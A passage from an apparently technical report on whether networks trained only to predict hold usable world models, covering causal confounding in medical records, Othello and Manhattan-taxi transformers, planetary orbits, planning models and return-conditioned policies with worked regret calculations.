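The proof can recover this information even if the predictor only guesses "flat" or "charged". Suppose the predictor cannot see the light, and an outsider tells it that someone will install a flat battery with probability λ and will otherwise tape the light on. If p is the chance of a flat battery when the light is taped on, the overall chance of a flat battery is λ + (1 − λ)p. When p is 0.2, the best guess changes from "charged" to "flat" as λ passes 0.375, so the outsider can calculate p from the switch point. When p is 0.69, the best guess is "flat" even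 when λ is 0, but the outsider can find a switch point by mixing in a charged battery instead. Richens and Everitt's algorithm searches for such switch points throughout the network. If the predictor states probabilities, the outsider can read off p directly.

Whether the theorem applies to a predictor therefore depends on whether it is robust, not on whether it has goals. Low log loss on the original records doesn't establish robustness, because both explanations of the light fit those records equally well. Richens and Everitt point out that this limits what any training method can achieve. A method that reliably produced robust predictors would have to identify which way the arrow points, and the records don't determine that without further assumptions.

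Some extra data could show whether the battery affects the light, even without records of the battery's condition. For example, if technicians fitted fresh batteries every night and the light then came on less often, the battery must affect the light.

The required robustness covers interventions on every variable in the environment, seen or unseen. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer interventions would still reveal part of the network. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

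### A perfect forecast that gives bad advice

A predictor trained on medical records can also be perfectly accurate about its data and wrong about the effects of acting. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Number treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
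| 500 severe | 450 | 50% | 30% |
| 500 mild | 50 | 90% | 80% |

The treatment helps both groups. But suppose the records show only whether each patient was treated and whether they recovered. Of the 500 treated patients, 270 recovered, or 54%. Of the 500 untreated patients, 375 recovered, or 75%. A predictor with the lowest possible log loss on these records gives treated patients a 54% chance of recovery and untreated patients a 75% chance.

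These are accurate forecasts for patients whose doctors chose the treatment in the usual way. They don't show what would happen if the hospital treated everyone. Writing s for severity, the two probabilities are

P(recovery | treated) = Σ P(recovery | treated, s) · P(s | treated) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.54,

P(recovery | do(treated)) = Σ P(recovery | treated, s) · P(s) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70.

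The "do" means that someone imposes the treatment regardless of severity. Treatment is evidence of severe illness in the first formula, because doctors mostly treat severe cases, but not in the second. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.75 in the records but 0.55 if the hospital treats nobody.

A hospital that followed the higher forecast would therefore stop the treatment, and 55% of its patients would recover instead of 70%. As the theorems about goals define regret, the hospital's would be 1 − 0.55/0.70 = 0.21, even though the predictor has no excess loss.

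More records of the same kind wouldn't help. In another hospital, doctors might choose the treatment by coin toss, and the treatment itself might reduce recovery from 75% to 54%. The two hospitals' records would have the same statistics, so the same predictor would be ideal for both, but the right advice would be the opposite. Richens and Everitt cite a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational data alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

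Recording severity before treatment would solve the first hospital's problem. The predictor could then give separate forecasts for severe and mild cases, and within each group the choice of treatment would carry no further information about the patient. The cart logs don't have this problem if the controllers responded only to what the logs contain. If the controllers also watched the track and pressed R only when it was clear, the log model's forecast of 0.8 would be too high for someone who pressed R without looking.

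Records can also include interventions. Suppose the hospital runs a trial that assigns the treatment at random, and the records identify the patients in it. The best forecast for a patient assigned to treatment in the trial is 0.70, while the best forecast for other treated patients is still 0.54. Ordinary next-token training rewards the predictor for learning both. The forecast a user gets depends on how the prompt describes the treatment. If the predictor's output determines who gets treated, the predictor may then use that decision as evidence that the patient is severely ill.

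## Do networks trained only to predict hold a model good enough to act on?

An exact next-token predictor determines the probability of every possible future, but no trained network is exact. Researchers have therefore looked for world models in networks trained on games, routes and orbits, where they can check the network against the known rules. They test whether the network represents the current state, whether it has learned how actions change that state, and whether its outputs are good enough to reach a goal. Several networks pass only one of these tests.

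### Boards and beliefs

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flipping each other's discs. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves. Although the lists never include the state of the board, a probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on that board.

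Researchers still disagree about how orderly this representation is. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) cites two further groups who argue that the represented board influences the predictions, and another that found the network's model of the game to be fragmented.

The 2024 paper *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* gave a second positive result. It trained small transformers on symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the current state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs after different histories form a fractal. A linear map from the network's activations to the triangle reproduced that fractal. The paper also tested the process in which every third symbol shows whether the previous two matched.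 The beliefs for that process appeared in the activations of all the layers combined but not in the last layer alone, which the paper's hypothesis allows.

Both results are about the current state, not directly about the transition function. A network can hardly track the state without some version of that function, but that version may work only on sequences like those in its training data.

### Routes through Manhattan

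Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and a token marking the end. The researchers built three training sets from these trips, one with shortest routes, one with shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and one with random walks. They trained transformers on each set to predict the next token.

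All three kinds of network did very well by the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was legal almost every time, and 97% of the routes generated by the shortest-path network were shortest paths. A probe identified the current intersection from that network's activations 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. They describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A predictor that gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because the columns take so long to fill. Vafa and colleagues also prove that exact next-token prediction would be enough to recover every legal sequence, but their example shows that a predictor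 can be almost right without tracking the board at all.

Their own tests use longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations. The researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network gave every token a probability above 0.01 when the same continuations followed the other route. The shortest-path network passed for 10% of the states tested, and the random-walk network for 50%. A second test checked whether the networks recognised continuations that were legal from one state but not from another. The random-walk network recognised all of them, and the shortest-path network only 20%.

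The researchers then drew the map implied by 6,400 generated trips. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a nonexistent street only when a trip required one. The random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, the researchers took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

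### Detours as a test of reaching goals

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network by replacing some of its chosen turns with random legal ones that always left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of trips that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
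| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

This is in effect a test of reaching goals under disturbance. The destination is the goal, the network's outputs are the actions, and the detours are the disturbance, since they replace some of the turns the network chooses. A driver with the true map would always reach the destination, so the network's average regret is 1 minus the figure in the table. For the shortest-path network, regret rises from 0.01 without detours to 0.92 when detours replace one turn in ten.

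The network's training could not have prevented this. A detour puts a turn in the context that no shortest path would include, and log loss on shortest paths does not constrain the network's forecasts after such a turn.

These failures are consistent with the theorems, which assume bounded regret rather than low log loss. The theorem of Richens and colleagues permits no error for transitions that are certain, and each legal turn leads to one intersection with certainty. Any policy with regret below some δ less than 1 on all the diagnostic goals would therefore determine the street map exactly. Reaching a single destination is a much simpler goal than the diagnostic ones, so even a perfect score in the detour test would not meet the theorem's assumption.

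Training data had the same effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two of the networks from Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic ones. The two had performed similarly at predicting next moves and on probes. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' moves, the synthetic-game network still produced valid games 97% of the time, and the championship network only 5%. Good players avoid most legal positions, so their games contain little evidence of which moves are legal there.

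### An accurate map inside a network that gets lost

A network can produce bad routes because its map is wrong or because it loses its place on a good map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the large random-walk network to find out which. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current intersection from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi as being next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network then chose the right final turn in more than half of the trials.

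To test whether the network had the transition rules, they inserted the representation of an intersection, supplied a turn, and checked which intersection's representation grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This is evidence of an imperfect transition function.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to how the network stores its map. The representations of thousands of intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they overlap. Late in a long trip, when the taxi is still far from its destination, the signal for the current position weakens, and the representation of a different intersection can become stronger. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in training-like trips and 5.4% in their test.

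Many of these slips do no harm. The network represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, so it mostly confuses those with one another. It can often recover using its record of recent positions.

Their results also cast doubt on the test with two routes to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the network located the shared intersection correctly after both routes, including 94 pairs that failed the test. It failed later, during long and unusual continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

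Losing track of the taxi's position explains only some of the network's failures. When the researchers supplied the correct position after every move, success in their hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, but more than a quarter of trips still failed.

The defence also doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths. The table compares networks by training data, size and objective.

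| Network | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection read correctly by a probe | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic, large | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, narrower | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, narrower, also predicting the next hidden vector | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

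Training data made by far the biggest difference. Extra width didn't help, since the narrower random-walk network handled detours better than the large one. The last row uses the additional objective from Teoh and colleagues, which mainly improved the representation of streets. In their own experiments on the random walks, they also recovered a more consistent map from a network trained this way than from one trained only on next tokens.

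### Probing compared with extraction from behaviour

The two taxi studies reached different conclusions about the same network because they used different methods. Their strengths and weaknesses are partly complementary.

| Method | What researchers need | What success shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing activations | Access to the network and the true states | The information is present | The network may not use it |
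| Editing activations | The same, plus a predicted effect of the edit | The information affects the output | The edit may create a condition that never arises naturally |
| Extraction from choices | Answers to queries, and evidence of competence | The choices determine a model | Losing track of position looks like a wrong map |

The theorems about agents justify extracting a world model from behaviour only when regret is low. Regret was high in the detour test, so the incoherent map reconstructed from the network's trips doesn't show whether the network contains an accurate one. Probing can find knowledge that isn't apparent from behaviour, but it can also find information that has no effect on behaviour.

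Balogh and Jelasity found signs of the second problem in chess. They trained 24 transformers on human, computer and random games with several objectives, then tested them against an adversary. The adversary played white and always made the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. None of the 24 networks always played legally, and the adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against each of the 12 networks trained on random games. The best next-token network trained on random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when it also chose white's moves and in 67% when white moved at random.

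Another adversary chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This attack should have worked well if the network relied on the representation the probe read, but against the same network it succeeded in 54% of games, less often than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted have no causal role in most of the networks. However, their probes read only the last layer. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues could read positions best at layer 18 of 48 and change the network's behaviour best at layer 11, so the chess networks may have used a board representation in an earlier layer.

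The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires competence on every goal, so the adversarial test is closer to its condition than average accuracy is. In their experiment, the recovered models were fairly accurate even though every agent failed completely on some goals. A network that an adversary can always defeat could therefore have a fairly good model of chess.

### Orbits and new tasks

A world model should also help with tasks the network wasn't trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

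They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

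This doesn't show that the network lacked a transition function. The orbits contain no actions, so the transition function specifies only the next positions, which Kepler's ellipses give accurately without reference to force. The comparison also favours the model that received the masses, because a light planet's own mass is a factor in the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit. Encoding that mass would therefore do little to improve predictions of position. This doesn't explain why the network failed to recover the force's dependence on distance.

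In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way the experiment encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these tokens still had an R² of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to compute. In simpler experiments with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the spatial map depended on the amount of data and the number of bins. Their fitted formula implies that with ten times as many bins, a network needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

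They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training contexts to make the network robust to its own small errors. Their transformers then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited the network to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian forces instead. Both versions were trained only to predict positions, and either account of the orbits was compatible with low prediction error. The length of the context determined which one the network learned.

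Vafa and colleagues also used a task very similar to the cart, in which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. Every network they trained on this task always predicted legal moves. They then trained the networks further on small datasets that gave each position an arbitrary label, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two histories ending at the same position. On a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformative network and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78.

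The networks tended to treat different states alike when the same moves were legal in both. In Othello, networks that had to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Next-move prediction rewards knowing which moves are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, alongside accurate representations of individual intersections. The grouping alone therefore isn't evidence that a network lacks a more accurate model.

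### A model that a planner can use

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a predictor's knowledge can support action. STRIPS, a long-established way of describing planning problems, lists the facts that must be true before each action and the facts the action makes true or false. For example, stacking block A on block B requires that the gripper is holding A and that nothing is on B.

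Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained transformers to predict whether each action in a sequence was possible after the earlier ones. They used 100,000 sequences for each of five types of problem, including stacking blocks, sliding puzzles and delivering packages. The sequences never listed the intermediate states, but they included special actions that set the initial facts and others that were possible only if a particular fact was true at the end.

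To extract a model, the researchers used a trained network to predict, after every step, which of these test actions were possible. These predictions gave them an estimate of the full state. They then compared the states before and after each action and took a majority vote on which facts the action changed. A standard planning program used the resulting rules to solve new problems.

In the task with eight blocks, an ordinary transformer classified 99.4% of its training sequences without error, but only 23.7% of sequences up to four times as long. The planner solved every test problem using rules the researchers extracted from the transformer's answers on the short sequences, but none using rules extracted from the long ones. The network had learned the transition rules but couldn't apply them reliably over many steps, much as the taxi network had learned a good map but lost track of its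 position. A variant whose attention favours the most recent relevant action was accurate on long sequences too.

This is a world model in the sense of the theorems, recovered from outputs alone without assuming any goals. But the training data was much more informative than ordinary text, because half of the sampled actions were impossible and labelled as such, whereas most records contain only what people did. The network only made predictions, and the planner chose the actions.

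The taxi network chooses its own turns, guided by more than a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that it also represents the direction to the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed the compass, the turns remained legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. Even with the compass, its routes wander and overshoot like the random walks in its training data. By adjusting a single direction in its activations, the researchers could shift its routes from extreme wandering to close to the shortest paths. The unmodified network already had the information to take much more direct routes, but its training had rewarded it for predicting wandering ones.

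## Does conditioning a predictor on success make it a competent agent?

The taxi network wandered because it had learned from random walks. Developers can get more purposeful choices from a predictor by having it forecast the next action in a log that ends in success, rather than in an ordinary log. This turns the predictor into a goal-conditioned policy, which often does better than the controllers it learned from. But its regret can still be high, even if all its forecasts are accurate.

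### Several forecasts from one record

An ideal predictor of the cart logs forecasts the controller's next action and the cart's next position. We can also use its probabilities to infer the likely action between two recorded positions. If the cart went from 0 to 1, for example, the controller must have pressed R. Zhu calls these three predictions a policy, a forward dynamics model and an inverse dynamics model, and describes them as conditionals of one joint distribution over actions and observations. On this view, a policy and a world model can be two conditional predictions from the same network.

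Conditioning on success extends the inverse forecast to a whole log. The predictor receives the starting position and the final outcome, and supplies an action in between. The simplest method is to put each log's outcome in its first token, train as usual, and then start a new log with the token for success. The Decision Transformer (Chen and colleagues, 2021) is similar but conditions on the total reward still to come. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods, some conditioned on a goal and others on an average reward, in one framework called reinforcement learning via supervised learning. The training still rewards only accurate forecasts of a fixed record, so the result is a pure predictor.

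### The conditioning formula

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action a, after a history h, in a log that ends in success:

P(a | h, success) = P(a | h) · P(success | h, a) / P(success | h).

Because the denominator is the same for every action, an action's probability is proportional to how often the logged controllers took it, multiplied by how often they succeeded after taking it. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for predictors that condition on total reward. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting policy as a reweighted version of the policy that produced the data.

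Suppose the cart can take either of two routes to a loading bay, which succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. If the logged controllers took each route half the time, multiplying each route's frequency by its success probability gives 0.45 and 0.30, so the conditioned predictor takes the better route with probability 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. Its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78, and its regret is 1 − 0.78/0.9 = 0.133. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for controllers that seldom took the better route.

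| Better route's share in the logs | Its share after conditioning | Success rate in the logs | Success rate after conditioning | Regret after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.286 |

For a single choice like this one, conditioning raises the success rate by the variance of the success rates across the logged choices, divided by their mean. It therefore never lowers the success rate here, but it raises it little if nearly all the controllers made the same choice. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action succeeds 99% of the time but makes up only 1% of the logged choices, while the other succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the remaining 99%. Multiplying success rate by frequency gives the same result for both actions, so the conditioned predictor chooses each half the time, and its regret is 0.495.

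Always taking the most probable action can make things worse. In the second row of the table, the worse route has a probability of 0.86 after conditioning, so the cart would take it every time. A better method is to query the predictor with and without the success token, and divide the first probability by the second. This removes the effect of the controllers' habits. The ratios are proportional to the routes' success rates, at 1.43 for the better route and 0.95 for the worse one. The predictor therefore had the information needed to choose the better route, although sampling its forecasts didn't use it.

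### Recovering the motor from an imperfect policy

The same point applies to the diagnostic goals. In the coin-tossers' archive of ten-try goals, where p_R was 0.7, an ideal predictor's first presses gave no information about the motor. Suppose each log now starts with a token recording whether the controller met the goal, and an outsider gives the predictor the success token.

The following calculation is this report's own. It assumes that the logged controllers were equally likely to complete the ten tries whether they pressed R or L first. Pressing R commits the controller to "at most k" successes in those tries, and pressing L commits it to "more than k". The base frequencies of the two first presses are equal, so the conditioned predictor presses R with probability F(k), where F(k) is the chance of at most k successes in ten tries.

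Nayebi's estimator adds up the probabilities of pressing L at every threshold. For the conditioned predictor, the probability at threshold k is the chance of more than k successes, and these chances sum to the average number of successes, 10 × 0.7 = 7. The estimate is therefore (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65, or in general p − 1/(2N) for N tries. An optimal controller also gives 0.65, but it would do so for any p between about 0.65 and 0.74 because its switch point stays the same, whereas the conditioned predictor's estimate changes with p. An outsider who knows that the predictor is calibrated can skip subtracting the 0.5 and recover 0.7 exactly.

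The predictor does this, but its regret is not low. At k = 6, it succeeds with probability 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, while the best choice would succeed with probability 0.65, so its regret is 0.16. The table also shows the results if only a tenth of the logged controllers started with R.

| Threshold k | Chance of pressing R, equal frequencies | Regret | Chance of pressing R, if 10% of logs start with R | Regret |
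|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.505 |

With equal frequencies, regret on these goals never exceeds 0.172. Cifuentes's theorem applies because it covers random policies with regret below one half, but it allows an error of up to 0.36 for ten tries. With unequal frequencies, regret exceeds one half at k = 8, so the guarantee no longer applies. Nayebi's estimator then returns 0.81, which is far from the true value.

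The outsider can still recover the motor probability in the second case. Without the success token, the predictor gives R a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. With the token, at k = 8, the odds rise to 0.63 to 1. The second odds are 5.7 times the first, which corresponds to F(8) = 0.85. Only p_R = 0.7 gives that value. An outsider can therefore learn about the environment from a calibrated predictor even where regret is high.

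The estimate of p_R depends on the assumption about completed tries. If controllers who started with L often gave up before the tenth try, the success token would favour R at every threshold, and the estimate would be too low.

### Conditioning on luck

A log can end in success because the controller was lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a game in which the recorded players took each of three actions equally often. The safe action always pays 1. The gamble pays 1 half the time, but heavy losses bring its average payoff down to −2.5. The third action never pays exactly 1. In the rounds that paid 1, players had taken the safe action two-thirds of the time and the gamble one-third of the time, so a predictor conditioned on a payoff of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average payoff is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17, and more data of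 the same kind wouldn't improve it.

This policy does fairly well by the theorems' definition of regret. If the goal is to be paid exactly 1, it succeeds five times in six, for a regret of 0.17. The losses don't affect this figure because they aren't part of the goal.

Choosing the wrong target can hurt performance even more. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.99, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Only the second action ever gives exactly 1, so a predictor conditioned on a reward of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.01 on average. Conditioning on 0.99 solves the problem, but the user has to know to choose that target.

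Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for environments where luck matters little. The average reward falls short of the requested total by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

H is the number of steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result. α is the smallest share of logs, from any starting state, that reached the requested total. The requested total must also decrease as rewards are received. If ε is zero and the requested total is the best achievable, the conditioned predictor is optimal. But with ten steps, an ε of 1% and an α of 10%, the bound is 12, which is more than the maximum possible total of 10. ε is zero for the taxi's streets but far from zero for the cart's motor.

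Paster and colleagues also prove which outcomes a conditioned predictor can achieve reliably. Given the history so far, learning the outcome must not change the probability of any next state. The ten-try goals fail this test. Suppose the controller has pressed L and needs more than six successes. In logs that end in success, the first try succeeds with probability 0.79 instead of 0.7, because those logs contain more good luck than average. An outsider who wants to recover the transition function from the predictor must therefore leave out the success token, which is what makes the predictor a policy.

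To fix this, Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which removes luck from the label. One network sorts the logs into groups, and another predicts the next state with the group as one of its inputs. Training adjusts the groups until they don't improve this prediction, while keeping them informative about the actions. ESPER then replaces each log's reward with its group's average and trains a predictor conditioned on that average. In the gambling example, a group might contain every round with the same action, so winning and losing gambles would both be labeled −2.5.

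Paster and colleagues compared this method with ordinary conditioning and with CQL, which estimates the value of each action. In the table, 1 is the best possible average score on each task.

| Task | Conditioned on actual reward | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

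### Success that depends on later choices

Even when luck doesn't affect the outcome, the chance of success after an action depends on what the logged controllers did next. A strong opening can have a poor record because most players who tried it made mistakes afterwards.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they open with a diamond and half of those they open with a heart, so a predictor trained on their games and conditioned on winning opens with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet it would always win after opening with a diamond, because every winning game that starts that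 way continues with two more diamonds. Its first choice reflects the random players' chances of completing the sequence rather than its own, a mismatch that Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence. The predictor wins two-thirds of its games, for a regret of one-third.

Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the predictor on its own games and conditioning on success again. In the card game, over the next three rounds, the chance of opening with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the chance of winning from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. They prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in any finite environment with a fixed number of steps and a success signal at the end, as long as the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

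They tested the method on tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random. A small transformer learned from all 255,168 possible games. When it moved first, it scored 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on victory, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.83. Each round trained the model only to predict, but the loop is closer to reinforcement learning than to pretraining, because the model's own moves had produced the games and conditioning selected the moves that won.

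A single round can also require an impractical amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic environment with two possible first actions. The better one leads to a state where each right move gives a reward of 1, and the worse one leads to a state where each right move gives 0.5. The logged controllers made the right move only 10% of the time after the better first action, but 50% of the time after the worse one. Moderate total rewards were therefore more common after the worse action, so conditioning on a moderate total favours it. Only a total above H/2, where H is the number of steps, favours the better action, and at most one log in 10^(H/2) reaches such a total, which is one in ten billion for 20 steps.

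A planner wouldn't need such a log, because it could combine transitions from different logs using dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to find the best action in earlier ones. A modest number of logs would contain every transition in this environment, and a predictor that modelled them accurately would contain the transition function. Conditioning on a high total would still fail, because the total describes a whole log rather than the individual transitions a planner would combine.

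### Taking its own actions as evidence

A predictor can also draw the wrong conclusions from actions it generates itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include where the prize was beforehand.

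The model is a perfect predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has chosen, it correctly forecasts a prize. But if the model's own output determines which box someone opens, the choice carries no information about the prize. The model still assigns the prize a probability of one, while the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. It is the same kind of confounding as in the hospital records, with the model in the doctors' position.

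The error does more damage over repeated choices. A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The expert is therefore six times as likely to choose machine 3 when machine 3 is the best as when machine 1 is, but machine 3 is only a third as likely to fail to pay. A model that treats its own choice of machine 3 as an expert's multiplies these two factors, so each failure doubles the odds it gives to machine 3 over machine 1 being the best. Counting only the failure would cut those odds to a third of their previous value.

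Ortega and colleagues ran this model three times, for 20 rounds each time, and it settled on the wrong machine in two of the runs. In one run it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When they stopped treating the model's own choices as evidence, it tried several machines and moved towards the best one in all three runs.

This repair treats each action as an intervention. The model updates on the results of its actions but not on the fact that it chose them. This requires a causal model of which hidden facts influenced the expert, and an ordinary next-token predictor doesn't supply one. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model chooses an action and the environment responds to it, but the log loss is computed on the action that an expert who can see the hidden facts would have taken at that point. The expert must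 be available during training. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same result from recordings alone.

Douglas and colleagues tested whether retraining on the model's own actions would help instead. They used a lock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew all 15 settings. The model trained on this data forecast that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, as it always did for the experts. Retraining on the model's own attempts cut the gap between this forecast and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. Its success rate at finding the code hardly changed (17.1% compared with 16.3%), so the retraining mainly corrected its forecasts.

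Language models can have the same problem, since writers often know things that their text doesn't state. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that a paper's author is Maxwell, then treats the name in its own output as evidence that the guess was right. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text makes the hidden facts fairly clear.

Conditioning on success can add to the error, as Ortega and colleagues also note. If some carts have worn motors and the logs don't record which ones, the predictor treats a success token as evidence that the motor is in good condition. It then steers as if it were, even though the user who typed the token knew nothing about the motor.

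### Choosing the best response to a forecast

Developers can avoid sampling actions from the predictor by using it only to forecast events and having a separate rule choose the best response. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies when this works in repeated games. In each round, a decision-maker picks an action, an opponent or nature sets a state, and the action and state determine the payoff under a known rule. The tokens are the states, such as an opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors.

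Their regret, unlike δ, is the average payoff per round of the best single action in hindsight, minus the decision-maker's own average payoff. It can be negative if switching between actions beats every fixed choice. If the model has learned exactly the distribution that the states come from, always choosing the best response gives an expected regret of zero or less. But an exact best response is predictable, so an opponent can make any such decision-maker do badly in some game.

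The remedy is to choose better actions with higher probability but not with certainty. Even then, the decision-maker does badly with some models. If a model always gives 1 a probability of one-third, for instance, the decision-maker mostly bets on 0 and loses during a long run of 1s. The decision-maker does much better with a model that forecasts each state roughly in proportion to how often it has occurred so far. With suitable randomisation and a fixed number of actions, regret over T rounds is then at most of order (log T)/√T against any opponent.

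Mohri and colleagues then prove that any predictor can be modified to have low regret while making nearly the same predictions on data like its training data. The modified predictor copies the original until the original's regret on the history so far becomes unusually high, and then switches to forecasting from past frequencies. It hardly ever switches on data like the training data. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the probabilities that the two predictors assign to any set of sequences can differ by as little as two in a million. We can therefore learn very little from a predictor's accuracy on such data about its regret against an opponent who behaves differently.

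The length of the model's context limits this repair. A model whose context holds only the last L tokens may be unable to distinguish two sources that produce the same stretches of L tokens, even when their full sequences are very different. Mohri and colleagues construct a model whose context is half the length of the game and prove that no other model with the same context length can both stay close to it and have low regret. If the modified model has a longer context, its regret falls roughly as one over the square root of the extra length.

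They trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits, in which each bit had a one-third chance of being 1 in the first half and a two-thirds chance in the second. The modified model kept the original's regret of about −0.16 on such sequences, and its regret was near or below zero on seven other sources. Its next-token probabilities differed from those of two ordinary models by 0.02 and 0.03 on average. The two ordinary models, trained from different random starts, differed from each other by 0.016.

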